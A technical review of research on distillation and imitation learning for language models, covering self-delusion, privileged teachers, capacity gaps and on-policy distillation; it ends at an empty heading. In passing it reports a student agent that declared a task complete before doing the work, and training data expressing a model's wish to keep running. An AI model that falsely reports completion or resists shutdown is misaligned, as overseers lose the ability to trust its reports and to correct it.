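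The error can make a model more confident after a failure. In another example from the same paper, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. The chance of that loss is 25% if machine 3 is the best and 75% if machine 1 is, so the odds that the best machine is 3 rather than 1 should fall to a third of what they were. But the deluded model also treats its own choice as the expert's, which multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, so they double instead.

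Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 rounds with each update, and machine 1 is the best in every run. In one run, the deluded model played machine 3 in 19 rounds, though it paid out only five times. In another, the model settled on machine 2. With the correct update, the model ended up playing mostly machine 1 in all three runs.

One proposed way to train a model to make the correct update is *counterfactual teaching*. The student acts, and then an expert who knows the hidden fact shows what it would have done. Training raises the probability of the expert's action, but the student's own action goes into the history. The procedure resembles DAgger but serves a different purpose. DAgger helps little when the student can already predict the teacher perfectly, whereas the bias from a hidden fact remains however capable the student is and however much data it has.

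Fixed logs don't allow this kind of teaching. If the expert opened box 2 and the student picks box 1, the log doesn't show what would have followed. Another log that begins with box 1 can't supply the missing result, because the prize may have been elsewhere. Ortega and colleagues consider the general problem unsolved, but they expect little harm when the student's observations already reveal most of what the expert knew.

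### Passive learners that learn to experiment

The logs may also show how the teacher found out what it needed to know. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents by behaviour cloning on such logs. In their simplest task, five variables influenced one another in ways that differed between episodes. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see what it affected. It then received the name of a variable to maximise and chose the best way to do so.

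D never influenced E in the training data, even indirectly, but it was the strongest influence on E in the tests. The cloned agent performed the experiments itself, discovered the new link and used it, earning close to the highest possible reward. Its choices matched the expert's better than they matched simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value so far. In a version with ten variables, where a cue marked five as relevant, the agent learned to experiment on exactly those five, even when it had never seen that combination in training.

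A harder task used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The agent had to pick the object that was unique in one of these features, without being told which feature mattered. It could first transform objects and see which choices earned a reward. During training, the agent also had to predict explanations, for example that the object was correct because its shape was unique. When it was trained without explanations, it learned and generalised less well.

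Explanations could even supply the reason for a choice when the logs were consistent with several. In one dataset, the correct object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the expert's choices did not show which feature mattered. When a different object was later unique in each feature, agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose by shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose by texture.

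Lampinen and colleagues also tested a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text. They gave it four worked examples in which the relevant feature was always one of the same two, then tested it on cases where a third feature was relevant. It could solve these cases only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. The experimenters had selected examples that worked well on the first two features, so the result shows what the model could do with a good prompt rather than how it would usually perform.

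These results are compatible with self-delusion. In the first task, the expert learned about the variables through experiments recorded in the log, so its later choices did not depend on hidden knowledge. A student that repeats the experiments gets the same kind of information. Lampinen and colleagues note that their systems were small, with few possible experiments and no feedback loops between variables. They expect agents with some active training to develop more robust strategies, and they do not claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

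### Learning from a whole training history

A record of a learner's progress contains more than a record of its final skill. For *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) saved the complete training histories of reinforcement learning agents on thousands of tasks and trained a student to predict each action from the episodes before it. Because the agents kept improving, the student could predict well only if it learned how earlier successes and failures changed the agents' behaviour.

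In one task, the agent had 20 steps to find an invisible goal in a dark room of 9 by 9 squares. In another, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, which could be placed in 81² = 6,561 combinations. The student had seen fewer than 2,000 of these in training, but it learned to perform almost perfectly on mostly new ones. Its network weights stayed fixed during testing, so it improved from episode to episode only because its input included its own earlier attempts.

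For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained an otherwise identical student on expert trajectories alone, and it failed to explore and improve in most of the tasks. When they started each student off with episodes from a half-trained agent, the expert-trained student played at about that agent's level, while the other student improved until it was nearly optimal. The other student had therefore learned how to search and how to learn from the results, which expert trajectories rarely show because the expert goes straight to the goal.

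Self-delusion is another possible explanation. An expert's first step is a clue to where the goal is, so a student trained on such steps may treat its own guesses as clues too. An agent early in training doesn't know where the goal is, so its actions reveal much less.

The student needed fewer steps to learn a new task than the agents it had learned from, although the agents ended up performing slightly better. Much of this speed came from the data collection, because the original algorithm ran many copies in parallel and the student learned from each copy's history separately. The method also needs an input long enough to hold two to four episodes, which makes long tasks difficult.

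### Teachers that have seen the answer

With language models, the better-informed teacher is often a copy of the student. In *on-policy self-distillation*, the student writes an answer, and training moves its probability for each token towards the one assigned by a copy that has also read the correct solution. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* that this matched a standard reinforcement learning method on competition mathematics while generating 8 to 12 times fewer tokens.

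Seeing the solution gives the teacher an advantage. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a small model continued from the beginnings of failed attempts. It reached the correct answer 77% of the time when shown the solution, 61% when shown only the final answer, and 37% when shown neither, so part of the advantage comes from knowing the final answer.

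Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, prove that the student can't close the whole gap. Its training loss is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}^{*}+I(Y_t;R\,|\,X,Y_{<t})$$

The first part measures how far the student's prediction is from the average of the teacher's predictions over all the solutions the teacher might have seen. The second measures how much the teacher's next token *Y_t* depends on the solution *R*, given the question *X* and the text so far. The student can reduce only the first part. In the corridor example, the student does best by giving "left" and "right" a probability of one half each, which leaves a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, however large its network.

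When Yang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in this way, its accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell. Its answers increasingly mentioned a "reference solution" that it had never received. They think that once the model is close to the average, each update mostly pulls it towards one solution. These pulls cancel out on average but can still accumulate during training, until the model begins to memorise links between questions and solutions.

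The damage can be worse when the model acts over several turns. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained agents to carry out tasks in simulated apps. In one example, the teacher had read instructions for finding the most frequently recommended artist and finished in two turns. The student had learned to work as quickly as the teacher, but without the knowledge that made this possible. It also took two turns, but it looked up playlists instead of recommendations, declared the task complete before calculating anything, and submitted a variable that did not exist.

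Training on confidently worded answers can lower a model's performance even when every answer is correct. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 difficult problems. It used words such as "wait" and "maybe" about 180 times per answer when working unaided, but only about 9 times when it could see the solution. They then fine-tuned the model on either 800 correct unaided answers or 800 correct answers written with the solution in view. Its score on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, fell from 54.8% to 51.0% after training on the unaided answers and to 20.2% after training on the others.

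The answers written with the solution were also about six times shorter, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of doubt. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) comes closer to isolating it. It fine-tuned two models on correct answers they had written when instructed to express no doubt. Their AIME24 scores fell from 13.3% to 6.7% and from 16.7% to 3.3%, but the test has 30 problems, so these drops are only two and four fewer correct answers.

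Self-distillation does not always have this effect. Kim and colleagues report that it quickly improved results in chemistry while making answers shorter. They suggest that a confident style is enough when tasks are similar, but that a model needs to express doubt to catch mistakes on varied or unfamiliar problems. Using a stronger teacher doesn't remove the problem. In *Privileged Teachers Were Never About Teaching Knowledge* (2026), a larger teacher improved a smaller model whether or not the teacher could see the solutions, but it helped less when it could.

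In models that handle images, the teacher's extra information is often a close-up of the relevant part of the picture. *CV-OPD* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) covered that part with random noise to test whether a student trained this way looks at it. The student still answered 48.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 42.9% for the model before training. With a black patch instead of noise, the difference was only one point, so the evidence that the student learned a shortcut is suggestive at best.

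*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, argues that the harm comes from the kind of information the teacher receives, not from self-distillation. It ranks the final answer as the riskiest kind. Su and colleagues instead changed how training uses the information. When an agent failed most attempts at a task, they added a short hint to its prompt, let it try again, and trained it on the reward with the hint still in the prompt. They did not train the agent to imitate a better-informed copy of itself. The table shows each model's average across eight measures of success, all tested without hints.

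| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Self-distillation | 3.4 | 5.3 | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.6 | 25.6 | 27.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with hints | 16.7 | 27.4 | 32.5 |

In most successful attempts with a hint, the hint strongly influenced only one turn. The agent could have produced the other turns without it, and Su and colleagues argue that this is why the training still helps once the hint is gone. Hints gave no advantage over ordinary reinforcement learning when the agent had first been fine-tuned on successful trajectories, which suggests they mainly help agents that rarely succeed alone.

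## Language models trained on another model's text

A student can lose skills even when its teacher had no hidden information. This may happen just because a different model wrote the training text. Such text is called *off-model*. The term is narrower than off-policy, because a student can write off-policy text itself. For example, if someone tells a student to talk like a pirate and then trains it on its responses with that instruction removed, the responses are off-policy but not off-model.

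Doubts about copying stronger models go back at least to *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), which examined small open models fine-tuned on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first found them about as good as ChatGPT, but closer testing showed that they had picked up its style and little of its knowledge. Many of today's student models can already reason well before such training, so it could also weaken their reasoning.

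### Chat answers that damage mathematics

In May 2026, researchers fine-tuned several models on other models' answers to Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. The fine-tuned models mostly kept their scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. But some did much worse on two sets of mathematics problems, and the size of the loss depended on which model was trained on which other model's answers. Removing the few mathematics questions from the Alpaca data made no difference.

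An MMLU answer is a single token, while the mathematics problems need long chains of reasoning, and performance fell more on the harder problems. Exposure bias would produce a similar pattern, but the researchers tested four explanations that were more specific.

Imitation of weak teachers does not seem to explain all of the loss. Qwen students got worse after training on text by Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both stronger than they were, and a regression across all the pairs predicted a substantial loss even when teacher and student were equally good. Imitation may still explain some of the loss, because a student might work out from ordinary chat how capable the writer is and lower its own performance to match. The Llama models fit this idea, since they were poor at mathematics and their text tended to harm other models.

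The student's loss of performance was only weakly related to the text's *perplexity*, which is high when the student gives the written tokens a low probability. Lists of three-digit numbers written by a teacher had a higher perplexity than its chat answers, yet training on them did much less damage. This makes it less likely that the damage came from text so surprising that fitting it moved the weights erratically.

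The researchers trained students on an equal mixture of the students' own answers, labelled "mode A", and a teacher's answers, labelled "mode B". When they trained only a small set of added weights, the students did worse in tests only under the mode B label. If fine-tuning had simply added noise to the weights, the students should have become worse in every context. When the researchers trained all the weights, Qwen students showed the same pattern, but a Llama student with 70 billion parameters got worse in both modes.

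The researchers favour the fourth explanation, that the student adopts a *reasoning style* it cannot use well. They use this term for a model's problem-solving habits, such as how it breaks problems into steps, what it checks and how it sets out its work. For example, Qwen models normally lay out mathematics with formatted equations, but stopped after training on text by a small Llama model.

If the student still has the skill, returning it to its old habits should restore its performance. A little training on chat answers that the student had written before the damage usually restored its mathematics quickly. Starting a solution with part of an answer from the undamaged student also helped. The same opening helped actual Llama models much less, so the benefit did not come simply from giving away part of the solution. Some Qwen models can answer with or without a separate stretch of reasoning.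 Training them only on direct answers harmed their mathematics less when reasoning was switched back on.

The researchers describe each of these results as weak evidence on its own, and the students may have lost something besides style. A damaged Qwen student given up to 64 attempts at each problem came closer to its original performance but did not catch up. Students trained on their own pirate talk lost almost nothing except on IFEval, although they don't normally write that way. The stylistic habits that matter are therefore probably the steps and checks in a solution, which can survive a change of vocabulary.

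*Learning What to Imitate* (2026) describes how this underperformance might arise at the level of tokens. A teacher model's solutions use its own notation, formatting and ways of doing arithmetic, so they include many positions where the student confidently predicts one token but the teacher wrote another. Such conflicts are much rarer in text the student writes itself.

### The same answers, rewritten by different models

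A teacher's text usually differs from a student's in content as well as style. To separate the two, de la Fuente and Conmy (*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, 2026) had different models rewrite the same set of GPT-4.1 answers. The answers expressed either concern for animals or a wish to keep the model running, and the rewrites made the reasons more explicit. The student was Qwen3.5-4B. The table shows its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, averaged over three training runs.

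| Writer of the rewrites | Animal welfare | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|
| The student itself | 67.2% | 68.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, a larger relative | 67.5% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1–60.4% | 57.1–60.4% |

Before training, the student scored about 73% to 74%, so training on even its own rewrites lowered its score by several points. Training on rewrites by GPT-4.1 and Claude lowered it two or three times as much. The larger Qwen model's rewrites did no more harm than the student's own, so the writer's strength does not seem to explain the larger drops.

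Some of the difference may arise because GPT-4.1's rewrites taught the intended trait more strongly than the student's own rewrites did. The effect also depended on the test. MMLU scores showed no clear difference between the writers, and on a set of mathematics problems, training lowered the student's scores regardless of who had written the text. The mathematics result fits poorly with the May experiments, in which mathematics suffered most.

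De la Fuente and Conmy then tested a remedy on a larger student, Qwen3-32B. They trained it on 9,963 examples in which Claude Opus applied a particular philosophy to a range of questions, and its GPQA score fell from about 70% to 48%. In another version, they used *replay*, mixing in 2,956 of the student's own answers to unrelated everyday requests, which made up 23% of the examples. The score was 68.7%, and the student still learned most of the intended behaviour. Adding the student's answers only after the main training also restored the score but eroded that behaviour.

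De la Fuente and Conmy tested whether replay helps simply by adding ordinary examples. They had Claude Sonnet answer the same everyday requests. The student scored 38.9% with Claude's answers in the mixture and 71.7% in a matching run with its own answers. They made this comparison only once, but the difference is large.

The student performed worse partly because it failed to finish some of its answers. After all of its weights were trained without replay, it gave a recognisable final answer to only about 71% of the questions, compared with about 98% before training. Allowing longer responses would not have helped much, because the student answered fairly quickly when it answered at all. It was also less accurate than the original model on the questions it did finish.

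Skipping the 5% of Claude's tokens to which the original student assigned the lowest probability raised the GPQA score after training from 48% to 63.3%, which gives some support to the idea that surprising text does harm. A few very surprising tokens could cause much of the damage even if a text's average surprise predicts it poorly.

The student and teacher can also write the training text together. *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) tried this with Qwen3-8B as the student. Training on text written by DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS alone made the student worse. Jointly written text improved results by 3.45% over DeepSeek-R1's text and by 16.79% over GPT-OSS's. With a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher, the advantage was only 1.07%.

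### Text from relatives and strangers

Text from a related Qwen model did little harm, which suggests that it matters how closely the writer and student are related. Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*. They had several models generate text without a prompt, then trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, which had only been through general pretraining, on about 5 million tokens from each.

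The smaller Qwen2.5 student improved most when trained on its own text, with gains in reasoning, mathematics and code, though some of them faded as training went on. Text by Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from the same series, came second. Text by Qwen3-8B, which is more capable but was trained with a different recipe, helped less. Text by a small Llama model helped least and often did harm. A Llama student gained no more from the Qwen text than from its own and did worse on two tests, which suggests that the Qwen text was not simply better. The Llama student gained little from any source, so training a model on its own text does not guarantee improvement.

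Alemohammad and colleagues also found that a text's average negative log-probability per token under the student did not predict whether the text would help. The average was almost the same for the Qwen student's own text (9.10) and the Llama text (9.01), but the two had opposite effects. In de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment, by contrast, the writers whose text was less probable under the student did more damage.

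Two texts can have the same average surprise even when only one contains a token that strongly conflicts with what the student expected. If the student gives each of 100 tokens a probability of 0.95, the total surprise is 100 × −log 0.95, or about 5.1. The total is also about 5.1 if it gives 99 tokens a probability of 0.995 and one a probability of 0.01. The promptless text was also unlike ordinary answers. Its average surprise of 9 means that the next token was about as hard to predict as a choice among 8,000 equally likely ones.

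*From Weeks to Hours* (2026) argues that keeping only the reasoning steps a student finds familiar throws out a teacher's most valuable contributions, such as an unexpected way to break up a problem. It instead chooses teachers by how easily the student can predict their restatement of the question. How well the student predicted the beginning of the reasoning was unrelated to the student's later accuracy. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) trained five students on solutions by each of eleven teachers and found that results depended heavily on which teacher was paired with which student.

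### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

A student sometimes learns less from a stronger teacher than from a weaker one, even if both teachers come from the same family. Researchers call this the *capacity gap*. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues studied it in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) by training students from scratch to match a teacher's full output probabilities. These students had no earlier skills or habits to lose, so the damage described above cannot explain their results.

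They measured each model by its cross-entropy, the average surprise per token on ordinary text, where lower is better. The students improved as their teachers did, up to a point, and then got worse. A slightly shortened form of the law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results is

$$L_S=L_T+m\left(L_T,\tilde L_S\right)\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

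Here *L_S* is the student's cross-entropy, *L_T* the teacher's, *N_S* the student's size and *D_S* the number of tokens it trains on. The other letters in the brackets are fitted constants. The product on the right is the student's shortfall in imitating the teacher. The factor *m* grows as the teacher improves relative to L̃_S, the cross-entropy the student would have reached by ordinary training on the same amount of text. A better teacher can therefore produce a worse student. For example, a teacher at 2.4 with a shortfall of 0.1 gives a student at 2.5, while a teacher at 2.2 with a shortfall of 0.4 gives a student at 2.6.

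The teacher's size affects the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy, so a small teacher trained for a long time can be as hard to imitate as a large one. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) had proposed that the best teacher is about 2.5 times as large as the student. Busbridge and colleagues regard this kind of rule as a special case that holds when teachers have had the most efficient amount of training for their size.

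The best-known evidence on existing models that learn from written solutions comes from Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged the scores on five tests. One comparison was between a teacher with 72 billion parameters and a teacher with 3 billion. The other was between two teachers of equal size, one of which wrote much longer reasoning. The table shows the difference in points, which is negative where the larger teacher or the longer reasoning produced a worse student.

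| Student's parameters | Larger teacher | Longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −3.5 | −4.7 |
| 1.5 billion | −0.8 | −7.1 |
| 3 billion | +0.3 | −3.1 |
| 7 billion | +6.6 | +1.7 |
| 14 billion | +3.0 | +4.9 |
| 32 billion | +6.5 | +13.7 |

The 3-billion-parameter student scored 45.9 points after training on a mixture of one part long reasoning to four parts short, compared with 40.3 after training on long reasoning alone and 43.4 on short alone. The tokens whose ranking changed most in training were words such as "wait", "But" and "Let", which suggests that the students picked up the teacher's style more readily than its ability.

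*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) compared the students' scores before and after training, which Li and colleagues had not done, and found that most students got worse, whichever teacher they learned from. The table above therefore mostly compares how much worse the students got. Li and colleagues had also kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removed one of the stronger teacher's main advantages.

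Kajitsuka and colleagues then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were at least 30 points ahead of the students, and used every correct solution each teacher produced. Most students now improved. The larger teacher still showed signs of a capacity gap on eight of the eleven tasks where training reliably helped, but the teacher with longer reasoning showed them on only two of ten. Where one teacher was much better than the other, its students did at least as well as the other's. Much of the stronger teacher's advantage came from supplying more correct solutions. On the two tasks where it supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many, most of its lead disappeared once both teachers supplied the same number.

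The capacity gap also appears in models that work as agents. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) recorded four teachers carrying out the same 8,100 computer tasks by typing commands, and kept only the successful attempts. They tested teachers and students on a separate benchmark.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Average turns | 8B student | 32B student |
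|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4 | 3.8 | 5.6 | 15.5 |
| GLM-5 | 56.2 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5 | 6.7 | 8.6 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3 | 7.3 | 10.5 | 20.6 |

Students trained on the best-performing teacher scored lowest, although the larger student still gained a great deal from every teacher. Yang and colleagues think students learned more from DeepSeek because it showed more of its work. It looked at the relevant file or folder before 13.4% of its actions, compared with 2.5% for Claude. A student copying Claude sees the right command without the inspection that a less capable model would need first. When the training skipped DeepSeek's relevant checks, the larger student's score fell from 20.6 to 17.2, whereas skipping the same number of random turns lowered it to 19.1. That difference is too small to account for the whole ranking. Longer records were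 not better in themselves, since students trained on DeepSeek's longest successful attempts did worse than those trained on its shortest. As in Li and colleagues' experiment, using only tasks that every teacher solved removed part of the strongest teacher's advantage.

*Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) reports a similar result on tasks that require learning from a supplied document. The strongest teacher, Kimi K3, scored 27.0 but produced the weakest student, at 19.7, while a middling teacher produced the best, at 22.8. Kimi K3's student wrote reasoning about as long as its teacher's but did not perform as well. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) tries to close such gaps by adapting the teacher to the student. Ordinary distillation from the student into the teacher destroyed the teacher's ability to reason, so the method uses reinforcement learning instead.

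### How much of the loss comes from poor tuning

Large losses of general skills are common in fine-tuned models already in use. In *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuned models with their originals, using 16 popular models for mathematics or coding and three of their own for estimating nutrition. The fine-tuned models scored an average of 33.2 points lower on general skills. One nutrition model answered "Hello, world!" with an amount of carbohydrate. Tang and colleagues reduced the loss by showing the fine-tuned model's answer to the original model, which then wrote the final answer. This kept 92% of the gains from fine-tuning and recovered 94% of the lost general performance, but it requires running both models.

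Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that much of this forgetting is avoidable. They varied the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size, the number of examples behind each update. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to use software tools. A setting with a lower learning rate and smaller batches scored only 1.03 points lower than another setting on the new task, but 9.27 points higher on older skills. Researchers who measured only the new task would choose the setting that causes more forgetting.

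Joshi and colleagues then chose the settings with the highest sum of the gain on the new task and the change in older skills. When the new task was science questions, the model gained 34.6 points on it and lost 1.4 on older skills. Choosing settings by the new task alone would have gained another 2.2 points and lost another 7.1. With carefully chosen settings, SFT did about as well on science and tool use as self-distillation on the student's own responses, a method researchers had recommended for preventing forgetting. Self-distillation was less sensitive to the settings but also needed tuning.

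On-policy training kept its advantage in some cases. On questions from the American bar exam, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on older skills, while self-distillation gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* likewise found that a smaller learning rate greatly reduced the damage from SFT, but none of the methods it tried eliminated the damage completely.

Poor tuning may also have inflated some of the evidence on the capacity gap. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that one proposed remedy had seemed to work largely because its settings led to fewer updates. But tuning does not explain why the choice of writer made a difference of roughly ten GPQA points in de la Fuente and Conmy's experiment. Joshi and colleagues do not establish why SFT causes forgetting. In their tests, most of the losses were on tasks that required a written response, such as code or a mathematical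 solution, while multiple-choice scores stayed fairly stable. A smaller learning rate may help because it changes the student's own way of working less.

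## Letting the student act and the teacher grade

A student fine-tuned on a teacher's text may pick up habits that it can't use well, and it never practises continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses both problems by having the student write the text. The teacher then calculates its own probability for each token.

### How the method works

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post that the AI company published in 2025, sets out a simple version:

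1. The student writes a response to a prompt, and the training program records the probability that the student gave each token.
2. The teacher reads the response and calculates its own probability for each of the same tokens.
3. The program gives each token a score, which is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's.
4. An update to the student's weights makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. The student then writes new responses, and the cycle starts again.

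If *y_t* is the token at position *t*, and *s_t* is the prompt together with the text so far, the score for a teacher π_T and a student π_θ is

$$\text{score}=\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the student is giving directions past the pillar in the corridor, and the next word can only be "left", "straight" or "right". The student gives each word a probability of one third. The teacher gives "left" and "right" 0.495 each and "straight", which leads into the pillar, 0.01. If the student writes "left", the score is log(0.495/0.333) = 0.40. If it writes "straight", the score is log(0.01/0.333) = −3.51, so the update strongly lowers that word's probability.

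Reinforcement learning usually gives a whole answer a single score, which doesn't show where the mistake was. Here the teacher scores every token. In an example from the post, a student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic and overlooked that ice melts. The tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning got the worst scores. The wrong final answer received no penalty because it followed predictably from the text before it. The scores therefore measure how plausible each token is given the previous ones.

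### Forward and reverse KL

At any given position, the average score over the tokens the student might write is minus the *reverse KL divergence* between the two models. The *forward KL divergence* swaps their roles:

$$\text{forward: }\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\|\pi_\theta)=\sum_v \pi_T(v)\log\frac{\pi_T(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}\qquad\quad \text{reverse: }\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\|\pi_T)=\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)}$$

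Each sum covers all possible next tokens *v*. Forward KL weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, so it is large when the student gives low probability to tokens the teacher often writes. Reverse KL weights them by the student's probabilities, so it is large when the student often writes tokens to which the teacher gives low probability. Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's text lowers the forward KL because the tokens in that text are sampled from the teacher's probabilities.

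The two divergences favour different students when an exact match with the teacher is out of reach, for instance because the student is too small. Suppose the student in the corridor can only choose between spreading its probability evenly and committing almost entirely to "left":

| | "left" | "straight" | "right" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 49.5% | 1% | 49.5% | – | – |
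| Even student | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Committed student | 98% | 1% | 1% | 1.59 | 0.63 |

The committed student has a high forward KL because it gives "right" a probability of only 0.01, which contributes 0.495 × log(0.495/0.01) = 1.93. The term for "left" is negative and brings the total down to 1.59. The even student has a high reverse KL because of "straight", which contributes 0.333 × log(0.333/0.01) = 1.17. Training on forward KL would therefore select the even student, which sends people into the pillar a third of the time, while training on reverse KL would select the committed one, which is nearly always correct but rarely mentions the second route.

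Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023) argued for reverse KL in *MiniLLM* because a small student can't cover everything a large teacher might write, and trying to makes it produce text that the teacher never would. According to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026), recent methods increasingly favour reverse KL because it has worked better in practice, although reverse KL can stay low even when the student matches the teacher poorly on less prominent tokens.

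The choice of divergence is separate from the choice of who writes the text. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) introduced *generalised knowledge distillation* (GKD), which allows any mixture of student-written and fixed text and several divergences. They took the idea of labelling the student's own situations from methods like DAgger. Their students had between 77 million and 800 million parameters, and the teacher had about 3 billion. On average, the students' gains from training on student-written text were 2.1 times those from standard distillation for summarising, 1.7 times for translation and 1.9 times for arithmetic. They used forward KL for summarising and arithmetic, so those gains came from changing who wrote the text, not from reverse KL. The best divergence varied by task, and reverse KL made the students' output less diverse.

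### The results that made the method popular

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-phase recipe for the smaller Qwen3 models. They first learned from responses that teachers had written, then wrote their own responses and learned to match a larger model's probabilities on them. Thinking Machines reproduces the report's comparison of two ways to continue after the first phase:

| Training | AIME24 | GPQA | GPU hours |
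|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Off-policy distillation, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Off-policy distillation, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results than reinforcement learning in a tenth of the computing time, but it needs a stronger model to act as the teacher. The table has no row for a student that received more off-policy distillation, so it doesn't show whether on-policy distillation is better than more training on a teacher's text.

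Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on responses to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME24. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, then raised the score to 70%. The teacher in this run was Qwen3-8B, which is no larger than the student. The company estimated that reaching 70% by further fine-tuning would have taken roughly two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation as distillation, depending on whether one counts the computation the teacher uses to write the text. It did not run this longer fine-tuning, so the estimate assumes that the earlier trend in the scores would have continued.

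The method is now common. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) keeps the two-phase recipe for models that handle images. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (Xie, Friedman and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 among the models whose developers use a version with several teachers. Developers train copies of one model to specialize in subjects such as mathematics or coding, and each specialist then scores a student's responses in its own subject. The developers of MAI-Thinking-1 and Step 3.5 Flash instead chose supervised fine-tuning on text the teachers wrote.

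### Responses written before training began

If a student mainly needs data from its current behaviour, fresh responses should work better than old ones. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* using *semi-on-policy distillation*. The student writes one response to each prompt before training starts, and the teacher calculates its probabilities for these responses once. Training then reuses the saved responses but recalculates the student's probabilities, and therefore the scores, at every step. The responses soon become off-policy as the student changes, although they were all written by the student rather than by another model.

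They compared the two methods on mathematics problems, using 17 pairs of students and teachers. Training on saved responses was up to 11.4 times faster, and by the end it had produced the better student in 14 pairs. The results depended heavily on the *overlap* between student and teacher, which is the average proportion of their 64 most probable next tokens that they shared before training. The table shows six of the pairs.

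| Student | Teacher | Overlap | Advantage of saved responses, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-235B Instruct | 56.9% | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B Instruct | 62.5% | +9.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 63.4% | +13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | Polaris-7B | 86.8% | −2.6 |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | its mathematics specialist | 89.3% | −0.1 |

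Across all 17 pairs, overlap correlated at −0.73 with the advantage of saved responses over the course of training. Many pairs share a student or a teacher, so they provide less evidence than 17 independent pairs would.

Zhao and colleagues think that a student very different from its teacher writes longer and longer responses during on-policy training, until the later parts no longer resemble anything the teacher would write. The teacher's scores for those parts then become unhelpful or even harmful. Allowing longer training responses harmed a student with low overlap with its teacher but helped one with high overlap. In another test, students with low overlap learned from saved responses before switching to fresh ones. They ended up performing about as well as students trained on fresh responses throughout, regardless of what they had gained before the switch.

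In both pairs tested, students still did worse when trained on teacher-written responses than on their own saved responses, even though the saved ones were out of date. Old text lowered accuracy in the earlier experiment on shortening a model's reasoning, but that model was learning to reproduce the text. Here the teacher's scores can also steer the student away from what it once wrote.

### Imitation with careful tuning

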